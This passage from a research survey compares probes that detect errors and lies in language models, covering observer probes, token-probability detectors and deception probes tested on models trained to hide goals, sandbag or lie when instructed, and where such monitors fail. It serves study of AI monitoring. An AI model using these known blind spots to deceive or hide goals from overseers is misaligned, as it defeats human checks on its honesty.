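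Fine-tuning could have hidden an advantage that models already had in judging their own answers, so the researchers also asked five models that had not been fine-tuned to judge their own and one another's answers. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five models' answers. On Mistral 7B's answers, Qwen had an AUROC of 0.844, while Mistral itself had 0.633. Qwen's lowest score, 0.794, was on its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. For example, a model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date will also judge that date to be correct when it checks the answer.

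Training on answers from several models also helped. Xiao and colleagues trained a Qwen3 8B on labeled answers from eight models, including Qwen3 8B itself. It predicted the correctness of Qwen3 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3 8B's answers. The eight-model version had eight times as many labeled answers, but most came from other models.

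In a variant that received the question and only the letter of the chosen answer, removing the name of the model that answered lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The name can let a predictor treat identical answers from different models differently, but it added little here because whether an exam answer is correct doesn't depend on which model gave it.

These results are encouraging for observer probing, but the choice of observer matters. Closed models often have more knowledge than the small open models that researchers use as observers, so the closer comparison is Llama judging Qwen's answers, where Llama scored 0.054 lower than Qwen did. An outsider can reduce such a loss by choosing a stronger observer, without access to the generator's hidden states.

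For answers based on source documents, the study by Rathmayr and colleagues doesn't include a comparison with the generators' own hidden states, and outsiders can't make one for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The other four generators in RAGTruth have public weights, so researchers could train the same kind of probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote each answer. Han and colleagues tested Llama models on claims those models had generated, but GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the claims, so these tests don't provide the missing comparison.

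### Using another model's confidence

Before these comparisons, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used the overlap in models' mistakes to estimate confidence. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 didn't return token probabilities at the time, so they gave each multiple-choice question to Llama 2 70B and used the probability Llama assigned to its own chosen answer as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer. The score didn't depend on which answer GPT-4 gave, even when it differed from Llama's.

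They measured success by the area under the coverage–accuracy curve, which differs from an AUROC. This measure sorts answers from most to least confident and averages the accuracy over every possible cutoff. If four answers in that order are right, right, wrong and right, the accuracies of the top one, two, three and four are 100%, 100%, 67% and 75%, which average about 85%. Random confidence scores would on average give the model's overall accuracy.

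GPT-4 answered an average of 73.5% of the questions correctly across 12 collections. Sorting its answers by its stated confidence gave 80.5%, and sorting them by Llama's probabilities gave 82.1%. For Claude, the figure rose from 73.5% to 76.3%. Sorting by probabilities from the smaller Llama 2 13B, which got only 47.2% of the questions right, still worked about as well as sorting by the closed models' stated confidence, or better.

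Part of the explanation is that GPT-4's stated confidence was crude. It gave the same value, 0.9, for half the questions. The researchers therefore combined the two scores:

confidence = (1 − α) × (GPT-4's stated confidence) + α × (Llama's probability)

This raised the result to 83.4%. An α as small as 0.001 worked well because it could separate answers with the same stated confidence. Adding agreement between repeated GPT-4 answers raised the result further, to 84.6%.

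The method works as long as the same questions are hard for both models. If Llama has learned the date of the first transistor but GPT-4 answers "1952", the wrong answer gets a high confidence score. An observer that processes GPT-4's answer might detect the mistake.

### The generator's own token probabilities

If an interface returns some of the generator's own token probabilities, they can reveal differences that an observer can't detect from the text alone. For example, two models might both write "1947", but model A gives it a probability of 0.98, while model B gives it 0.35 and divides the rest among nearby years.

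*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOS-Net, a detector that uses these probabilities. At each position in an answer, LOS-Net takes the highest next-token probabilities in order, the probability of the token the model produced, and that token's rank. The other tokens' probabilities matter because a token with a probability of 0.5 may have one strong competitor or dozens of weak ones. A small neural network with about a million parameters combines the measurements from the whole answer into one score.

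The researchers tested LOS-Net on factual questions from HotpotQA, classification of film reviews as positive or negative, and questions about film roles. The table gives the AUROC for detecting incorrect answers.

| Generator and task | Semantic entropy | LOS-Net | Probe on the generator's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.677 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews | 0.624 | 0.947 | 0.920 |
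| Mistral 7B, film roles | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.656 | 0.726 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 0.750 | 0.906 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B, film roles | 0.723 | 0.774 | 0.780 |

LOS-Net did about as well as the probe in most cases and much better on Llama's film reviews. A model calculates its token probabilities from its hidden states, so the probabilities can't contain more information than the full set of hidden states. LOS-Net must therefore have done better on the reviews by making better use of the information it had. The probe was clearly better only on Llama's HotpotQA answers, where access to hidden states improved the score by 0.044.

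All of these results come from open models, and most use the 1,000 highest probabilities for each token. Closed models' interfaces return far fewer. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues limited LOS-Net to the ten highest, its AUROC on Mistral's HotpotQA answers fell only from 0.729 to 0.718. OpenAI's interface returned up to 20 at the time, so LOS-Net could run on OpenAI's models.

Without further training, a LOS-Net trained on one model's errors didn't outperform simpler probability measures on another model. After further training on labeled answers from the new model, it outperformed the best simple measure in 15 of 18 cases. Using it on a closed model would therefore probably require labeled answers from that model.

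Token probabilities may also reveal less about models that reason before they answer. If a model guesses "1947" in its hidden reasoning and then copies the date into its answer, the copied token can have a probability close to 1. The uncertainty would appear in the probabilities for the reasoning, which the interface may not return. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't test this case.

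## Can these probes tell whether a closed model is lying?

An observer can flag a closed model's false statements, but it can't tell from the text alone which are lies, because that depends on what the generator believed. Most deception probes therefore use the lying model's own hidden states. Even then, a probe that detects one kind of lie often fails on another.

### Lies and mistakes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. This is narrower than deception because it leaves out intent and misleading true statements.

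A lie also differs from a factual error. One model may have learned the wrong capital of Australia in training and answer "Sydney" whenever asked. Another may answer "Canberra" to a plain question but "Sydney" when instructed to mislead the user.

| The model believes | The model writes | Factual error? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | Yes | No |
| Canberra | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | Yes | Yes |
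| Canberra | "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | No | No |
| Sydney | "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | No | Yes |

An observer that has learned Australia's capital would flag the answer "Sydney" whether the model that wrote it was lying or mistaken. Identical texts get identical scores, so the observer's AUROC for separating these two cases is 0.5. It would also miss the lie if a model believed the capital was Sydney and wrote "Canberra" to deceive.

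Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three signs of what a model believed: clear evidence earlier in the conversation, such as a search result; the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to say otherwise; or training in which it could have done well only by learning the fact. These signs are not always reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie for experiments may not hold the beliefs that researchers attribute to them.

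### How researchers train a deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely used probe design in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Take simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Feed each statement to the model twice, as if it were the model's own reply. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive one.
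3. Record the hidden states of the reply's tokens at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens.
4. Train a linear probe to predict which prompt came before the reply.

Leaving out the last tokens cuts the example off at about "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. The probe therefore can't use the statement's truth and must rely on the effect of the prompt.

This design doesn't suit an observer that receives only the reply, because each reply appears once with each label and the observer's hidden states would be the same both times. An observer that also received the prompts could learn to recognize an instruction to deceive, but outsiders usually can't read a closed model's hidden instructions.

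Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues got much less consistent results when they applied the design to Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets of the model's own answers. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly asks for lies, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On a set of known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

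The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Picking the best prompts for each collection raised the average AUROC to 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to pick them, so 0.797 is an upper limit that a real monitor might not reach.

### When the text gives the lie away

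Many tests of deception probes use lies that a reader could identify from text. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses four of the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which GPT-4o labeled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. GPT-4o had no access to the responding model's hidden states, so a good enough reader could in principle reproduce its labels without them.

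In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much a reply's text reveals about whether the model is lying. They used Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' collection of honest and deceptive replies by open models. In its "instructed deception" setting, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, a Llama model told to deceive replied that Bishkek "is actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine".

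A small classifier given only word counts from the question and reply had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.91 on four open models. Adding token probabilities and the model's own hidden states raised the AUROCs to 0.98 to 1.00. Most of the gain came from the hidden state nearest the output, so an auditor checking for this kind of lie might need access to only one layer.

The text contains more information than this classifier could use. The test includes only statements that the model answers correctly under neutral prompts, and a reply counts as a lie only if it gives the wrong answer. A reader who knows the relevant facts, such as that Bishkek is a city, could therefore find nearly all the lies by checking the replies for errors, but only because the data contain almost no honest mistakes.

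Goyal and colleagues also included the system prompt when they ran each transcript through the model again, although they hid it from the classifier. The hidden states could therefore reflect the instruction to lie, an advantage that an outsider's observer would lack.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence that probes do pick up such instructions. He told Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but in 29% to 41% of cases they answered correctly anyway. He kept these answers in the data, labeled as deceptive. With the 4B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model had answered falsely and 0.999 when it had answered correctly, so the probe evidently didn't depend on the reply being false. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or just the deceptive prompt.

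### Lies that depend on a separately established belief

Three other settings in Liars' Bench are closer to the Australian example. In these, Kretschmar and colleagues used separate neutral prompts to establish what the model believed, so a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the reply is a lie.

- **Denying knowledge.** A user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question about biological, chemical or computer security. Saying "I don't know" is a lie if the model had an answer under neutral conditions.
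- **Switching answers.** The user asks for the answer itself, as a single letter. The reply is a lie if it differs from the letter the model chose under neutral conditions.
- **Misdescribing itself.** The user asks, for example, whether the model would rather call itself selfish or supportive. The reply is a lie if it contradicts the model's usual description of itself.

Goyal and colleagues trained their classifiers on instructed deception and tested them on these settings without retraining. The table gives the AUROCs. The last column is for classifiers that combine the text with token probabilities and hidden states from the model that wrote the reply.

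| Setting | Model | Text only | With the model's own hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denying knowledge | Mistral Small 24B | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| Denying knowledge | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Switching answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Switching answers | Mistral Small 24B | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Switching answers | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.530 | 0.743 |
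| Misdescribing itself | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Misdescribing itself | Gemma 3 27B | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Hidden states helped in every row, but most results are far below the 0.98 or more achieved on instructed deception. Two of the three results for switched answers are slightly worse than guessing. In that setting, adding only token probabilities to the text worked better for all three models than also adding hidden states. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the hidden states led the classifier to specialize in the kind of lie it was trained on.

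A classifier trained on one kind of lie may rely on the wrong clues for another, so the low text-only scores don't mean that the text is uninformative. For example, 125 of Llama's 139 lies about its knowledge begin with words like "No" or "I don't", compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flagged these openings would have an AUROC of about 0.92 on Llama, 0.96 on Qwen and 0.68 on Mistral. That beats the hidden-state classifier by a wide margin on Llama and clearly on Qwen, and matches it on Mistral.

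The rule works because most honest replies admit to knowing the answer. Goyal and colleagues removed this clue in another test by using only replies that deny knowledge, some of which are honest. The AUROC with hidden states was then between 0.62 and 0.69. An observer might also have some success on these replies, because a capable model that claims not to know the answer to an easy question is more likely to be lying. But Goyal and colleagues ran every transcript through the model that wrote it, so we can't tell from their study how an observer would compare.

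### From one kind of lie to another

Kumar measured how well probes transfer between three kinds of deception within the same model: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and MASK answers that contradict the model's beliefs. Probes trained and tested on the same kind all had AUROCs of at least 0.98. But with Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on false answers had an AUROC of only 0.147 on the MASK answers, meaning it usually ranked deceptive answers as less deceptive than honest ones.

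A reversed ranking is more harmful than a random one, because anyone who trusts the probe will tend to check the honest answers and let the lies through. Flipping the scores would fix this case, but knowing to flip them requires labeled examples of the new kind of lie. Training the probe at the layer that worked best for the new kind of lie didn't solve the problem.

The performance of the 27B Gemma model's probe also fell to chance when the model wrote in different styles, such as those of a pirate, a poet or a robot. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. Narrow training data therefore explains much of this drop, but the experiment doesn't show that training on more styles would help a probe recognize new kinds of lies.

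In one independent test, five smaller open models (1B to 9B parameters) processed honest and deceptive responses by Llama 3.3 70B from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The tester trained a separate probe for each model on each dataset. On held-out responses from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468.

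Probes on small models can separate another model's deceptive responses from its honest ones when trained and tested on the same dataset. But the small models had not decided to deceive, so their hidden states could reflect only the text they were given. On the sandbagging data, even the 1B model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests that the deceptive responses shared an obvious feature. Probes trained on role-play usually rated the honest responses in the sandbagging data as more deceptive than the deceptive ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 across all five models. The probes had probably learned features specific to each dataset, such as answer format, more than a general sign of deception.

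The test doesn't measure how well observer probes would detect a closed model's lies, since the 70B Llama is an open model. *Did you lie?* cites a finding that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed poorly on the closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Rift* (2026) reports better transfer between model families, but its method requires the hidden states of both models.

### The same denial from an honest and a dishonest model

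Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to make probes more general by training them on FIBS, a much more varied collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each transcript is labeled by whether the last reply contradicts something in the conversation or a well-known fact. Other models or people had written all of the transcripts used for most of the probed models, so those probes relied on label reuse.

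They then tested the probes on versions of Qwen3.6 27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They compared two versions that denied the same goal, one of which was lying and the other honest. A probe on the two versions' hidden states separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. An observer given only the denial could not have told them apart.

In another test, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally for customers on the free tier. The model denied having this goal to both groups. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the same denial can be a lie when the model tells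 it to a business customer and honest when it tells it to a free user.

Across eight such models, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five and 0.63 for the worst, a model that was supposed to secretly underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have represented its goal when it denied having it. When they put an example of the hidden behavior in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows that these probes are hard to evaluate, because a low score can mean either that the probe missed a lie or that the model wasn't lying.

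A simpler method did about as well without a probe. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated

score = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

where p is the probability that the model gives each reply. A model can be more likely to answer "Yes" overall and still give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. An outsider could try this on any closed model that returns token probabilities, although Hollinsworth and colleagues tested it only on open models.

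### What an observer could still catch

Flagging a false statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is still useful, because someone can then investigate whether the model had information indicating that it was false.

This works only if the observer doesn't share the generator's blind spots. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a case with 90 politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models are known to make false statements. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the answers, reasoning that it didn't share the censorship. Probes on the Chinese models' own hidden states agreed closely with its labels, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

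The test was easier than real use would be, because the researchers kept only answers that Claude rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The labels also recorded whether the answers were false, not whether the models believed them. The test still suggests that an observer model from a different developer may detect falsehoods that a related model would miss.

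Detecting contradictions within a conversation requires less outside knowledge. Suppose a program reports to a closed model that three tests failed, and the model tells the user that all the tests passed. An observer that receives the whole exchange can compare the two statements, much as it compares an answer with its source documents. Many FIBS transcripts contain such contradictions, and the transcripts' labels don't depend on which model wrote them. But a contradiction can also be a mistake rather than a lie, for instance if the model overlooked the report in a long conversation.

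An outsider can also collect more evidence by asking the closed model further questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions that a model answered the same way every time. They then added a note saying that the answer key marked a different choice. Qwen3.5 397B, for example, chose C all ten times on a question about the Paleolithic, but argued for D after the note. The researchers then asked it whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and supplied "Yes" as its reply. Its earlier choice of C shows that this reply is false.

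The same procedure would work on a closed model without a probe, since it requires only repeated questions. An observer could help by comparing longer answers, where contradictions are harder to spot. Neither the procedure nor the observer would help if the model denied a hidden goal however the question was worded and never acted on it during the test, because nothing in its answers would contradict the denial.

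## What happens when the text, the topic or the error rate differs from the training data?

People who want to check a closed model's text rarely have labeled training data that closely matches it. A change in which model wrote the text seems to matter least. In tests between open models, probes usually lose only a few hundredths of AUROC on another model's text. A change of task can reduce performance much more. When the text contains few errors, most of a probe's warnings can be false even if the probe ranks answers as well as before.

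### Training on another model's mistakes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested label reuse in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had five open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, then picked out these details and searched the web for each one. The researchers counted a detail as an error if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information, so the errors could include true but obscure details.

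A person who independently checked 50 of the details agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into 100 passages based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged details. Claude produced both the training and test labels, so some of the probes' accuracy may come from learning what Claude tends to flag.

The study compares two kinds of probe. The first is a linear probe that scores every token and gives each detail the highest score among its tokens. The second adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a set of small trainable matrices in the model's earlier layers, so training changes the hidden states as well as the probe. The table gives results for two Llama models on their own answers to LongFact prompts.

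| Method | AUROC, 8B | AUROC, 70B | Errors caught at 10% false alarms, 8B | Errors caught at 10% false alarms, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.714 | 27% | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 59% | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.905 | 68% | 72% |

These probes relied on label reuse, because their roughly 25,000 training answers came from all five models. To isolate the effect of which model wrote the answers, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each model on that model's answers alone and applied it to answers by the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers. In a separate test of label reuse, a probe for Mistral Small 24B trained on answers by Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers.

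The probes processed the original answers, whereas Han and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every claim first. Differences in style between these five models therefore seem to reduce the probes' performance only slightly. But none of the five is a closed model, and the training and test answers came from the same kinds of prompts and the same annotator. An outsider checking a closed model would usually face several differences from the training data at once.

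Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, although their LoRA matrices also had more trainable parameters. All the probes did worse on text by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that this text includes correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, which its probe has trouble telling from errors. In Han and colleagues' results on Llama text, probes didn't consistently do worse as the model that wrote the text got larger.

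*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a similar test on short answers to TriviaQA questions. It trains each detector on answers from the detector's own model, then applies it to other models' answers. The size of the detector's model mattered more than whether that model had written the answer, though patterns specific to the writing model did help. Gupta and Buscaldi looked for the exact token where an error begins, and found that a model observing the text could match or beat the model that generated it, even when the observer was smaller.

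A team could therefore train a probe on labeled text from open models and expect it to perform almost as well when only the model that wrote the text changes. The evidence is weaker for closed models, because Han and colleagues found a much larger gap between Llama text and GPT-4o-mini text.

### Errors made on purpose

Labeling takes less work when researchers insert the errors themselves, because they know where the errors are. In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether probes trained on errors created by editing could find natural ones. The natural errors came from text that Llama 2 13B generated normally, while the edited examples used text written by people. For news summaries, editors had inserted errors into the summaries. For dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, the researchers mostly edited the source material instead.

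The table gives F1. The third row shows the result of flagging answers at random, at whatever rate gives the best F1.

| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Natural errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edited errors | Natural errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random flagging | Natural errors | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
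| Natural errors | Edited errors | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Edited errors | Edited errors | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on edited errors reached 0.99 on other edited errors but only matched random flagging on natural ones. It did slightly better than random on dialogue replies and clearly better on news summaries, even though for the summaries it had fewer than half as many training examples as the probe trained on natural errors.

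Training on natural errors and testing on edited ones worked well for dialogue and restaurants but failed on news. The probe scored 0.17 on news, which means it missed most of the errors. Half the edited news summaries contained an error, so flagging every summary would have scored 0.67.

These drops reflect a change of writer as well as the difference between natural and edited errors, since Llama wrote the natural examples and people wrote the edited ones. CH-Wang and colleagues also note that the two sets of news summaries had different annotation instructions. The mix of errors can also matter. In their data, details missing from the source were 1.8 times as common as contradictions of it, and probes detected them more easily.

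Later studies show a similar gap. The probe in *A Single Direction of Truth* was nearly perfect on details invented on request, but Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had much lower F1 scores on natural errors. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in observers, answer length and error rate.

### New topics and tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They used seven question datasets and three open models, mainly Qwen2.5 7B, and probed the hidden state at the end of the model's own answer. Probes transferred reasonably well among three general-knowledge datasets, but poorly between general knowledge and biology or mathematics.

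The researchers then compared the directions of the probes' weights using cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = w·v / (‖w‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two probes' weights is 1 when the probes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the general-knowledge collections, scored above 0.7. Pairs with more similar weights tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

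Azizian and colleagues describe most of these directions as nearly orthogonal, which seems too strong. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Even a cosine of 0.3 could reflect something shared, because two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's hidden states would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The drops in AUROC are better evidence of the practical problem.

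They also tried probes whose weights were mostly zero, like those of Han and colleagues. Probes for different tasks usually shared less than 15% of their nonzero weights. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because when several entries of the hidden state carry the same information, this kind of training may put the weight on a different one each time.

Probes trained on six of the seven tasks together still did substantially worse on the remaining task than a probe trained on it. A more complex classifier that combined 16 small neural networks did no better. But when the researchers included all seven tasks in training, a single linear probe came close to the performance of the specialized ones.

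Observer probing has the same difficulty. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes only on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. The ranges below cover their four observers.

| HaluEval task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarization | 0.643–0.704 |

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the middle row. The probes were trained on its summaries, but their AUROCs were still 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's.

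More elaborate detectors have the same problem. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested ReDeEP, which compares a generator's use of its source with its use of stored knowledge. With settings tuned on the RAGTruth dataset, ReDeEP did no better than guessing on the Dolly dataset, though it lost only a little accuracy when tuned on Dolly and tested on RAGTruth. Other detectors also lost much of their accuracy when moved between datasets, and simple linear probes often did as well as the complex methods.

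Obeso and colleagues got better results on a set of medical questions they hadn't used in training. Their linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.873 on the answers, about the same as on LongFact. However, the training prompts also covered medicine, along with law, science, history and other fields, so the subject wasn't entirely new.

The same probes reached AUROCs of 0.845 and 0.864 on mathematics problems, although they were trained only on factual details. This seems to conflict with the failures that Azizian and colleagues found. The more varied training text may have helped. The scoring method may also have raised the AUROC. Each solution got the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions had more chances of a high score. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, length alone would improve the AUROC. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, did as well as the linear probe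 on the 8B Llama's solutions.

The length of the training text matters too. In the same study, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers. On long answers, the probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind those trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. Short trivia answers are easier to label, but long, varied answers seem to be the safer choice for training.

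In the 2023 study by CH-Wang and colleagues, a probe trained on news summaries had an F1 of just 0.06 on restaurant descriptions. The probe may have ranked the descriptions better than this suggests, because F1 depends on the threshold. A probe that gives every description a low score will flag almost none of them, even if those with errors score slightly higher than the rest.

### When errors are rare

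Precision, the share of flagged answers that really are bad, depends on how common bad answers are:

precision = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of answers that are bad, c is the share of bad answers the probe catches, and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. Suppose a probe catches 80% of bad answers and flags 20% of good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

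| Share of bad answers | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 34.9% (all RAGTruth test answers) | 279 | 130 | 68% | 0.74 |
| 9.3% (GPT-4's RAGTruth answers) | 74 | 181 | 29% | 0.43 |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% | 0.14 |

Good and bad answers each keep the same distribution of probe scores in every row, so the probe's AUROC doesn't change. But at GPT-4's error rate, about seven in ten flagged answers are good.

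The actual results from Rathmayr and colleagues are close to this example. With a threshold of 0.5, their probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all the test answers, but only about 0.40 on those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Errors are rarer in these two models' answers, and that alone would produce most of the drop in F1, though the probe also ranks their answers less accurately. Averaging the probe's scores with those from LettuceDetect raised F1 on the two closed models to between 0.56 and 0.58.

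The effect is even stronger for detectors that score single tokens. In Gupta and Buscaldi's test on text by SmolLM2, a small open model, only 2.4% of tokens began an unsupported or false passage. A simple neural network detected these tokens with an AUROC of 0.900, but it found only 39% of them, and only 32% of the tokens it flagged began such a passage. On RAGTruth answers by Mistral 7B, where 57 of 11,914 tokens began an error, no version of their detector had an F1 above 0.28 on those tokens.

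### Scores and thresholds on new text

A change in error rate also affects what a score means. Rathmayr and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error. They sorted answers into groups by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its answers that were bad:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average score − share of bad answers|

Across all test answers, the calibration error was between 0.073 and 0.088, depending on the observer, and 0.5 was close to the best threshold. For some individual tasks, the error reached 0.121.

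If only the error rate changes, a simple correction is possible. It uses odds, the chance that an answer is bad divided by the chance that it is good:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of a bad answer) / (old odds of a bad answer)

The odds of a bad answer are 0.349/0.651, or 0.54, across RAGTruth's whole test set and 0.093/0.907, or 0.10, for GPT-4, so the correction multiplies all odds by about 0.19. If a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of a bad answer before the correction, it means about a 16% chance afterward. A bad answer would then be more likely than not only at scores above about 0.84.

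The correction assumes that GPT-4's good answers resemble other models' good answers, and likewise for bad answers. It doesn't help if the probe ranks GPT-4's answers less accurately than other models' answers, and it requires an estimate of GPT-4's error rate.

Thresholds are even less reliable when the task changes. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and used them to accept or reject answers on the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of them on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of tests.

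The researchers then tried conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set limit if new cases resemble the labeled ones. The average error rate fell to 25%, but the worst fifth of tests still had rates of 47% or more. A stricter version designed for multiple tasks lowered the average to 9% but also rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

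A more dependable way to choose a threshold is to label some of the closed model's answers to the questions it will face in use. This can take a lot of work when errors are rare. At GPT-4's error rate on RAGTruth, finding 50 bad answers would require labeling about 540.

The observer also has to stay the same. In the tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, accidentally loading it at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. This drop can be larger than the one caused by an unfamiliar generator, and someone who compresses an observer to save memory could cause it without noticing.

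### The age of the closed models

Most of the results on closed models come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, with a few from the newer GPT-4.1-mini. The closed models people use in late 2026 are much more capable.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes on the same questions, which would lower a probe's precision even if it ranked their answers equally well. Their remaining mistakes may also concern facts that a small observer model never learned. The drop Obeso and colleagues found on larger models' text is a reason for concern, although it comes from open models.

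Gaps in the observer's knowledge should matter less when it checks answers against source documents. But the documents in current systems can be much longer than those in the tests. The longest RAGTruth test input was roughly 2,700 tokens, about two thirds of the 4,096-token limit that Rathmayr and colleagues set. All of their data were in English.

Old test data may also make probes look better than they are. RAGTruth was public before any of the four observers in that study was released, so they may have been trained on its answers. Testing on fresh answers from a new closed model would avoid this problem.

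An outsider could also replace a 2024 observer with a stronger open model and retrain the probe on the same labels. Rathmayr and colleagues needed less than an hour per observer to extract new hidden states. Larger detector models did better in both *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, so the gap in knowledge between the generator and the observer may matter more than the generator's age.

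Testing this on a current closed model would require a lot of labeling if its errors are rare. Annotators could label its answers to RAGTruth's questions under the original rules, but at an error rate of 2% they would have to label about 2,500 answers to find 50 with errors.

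## Can a trained probe be moved from one model's hidden states to another's?

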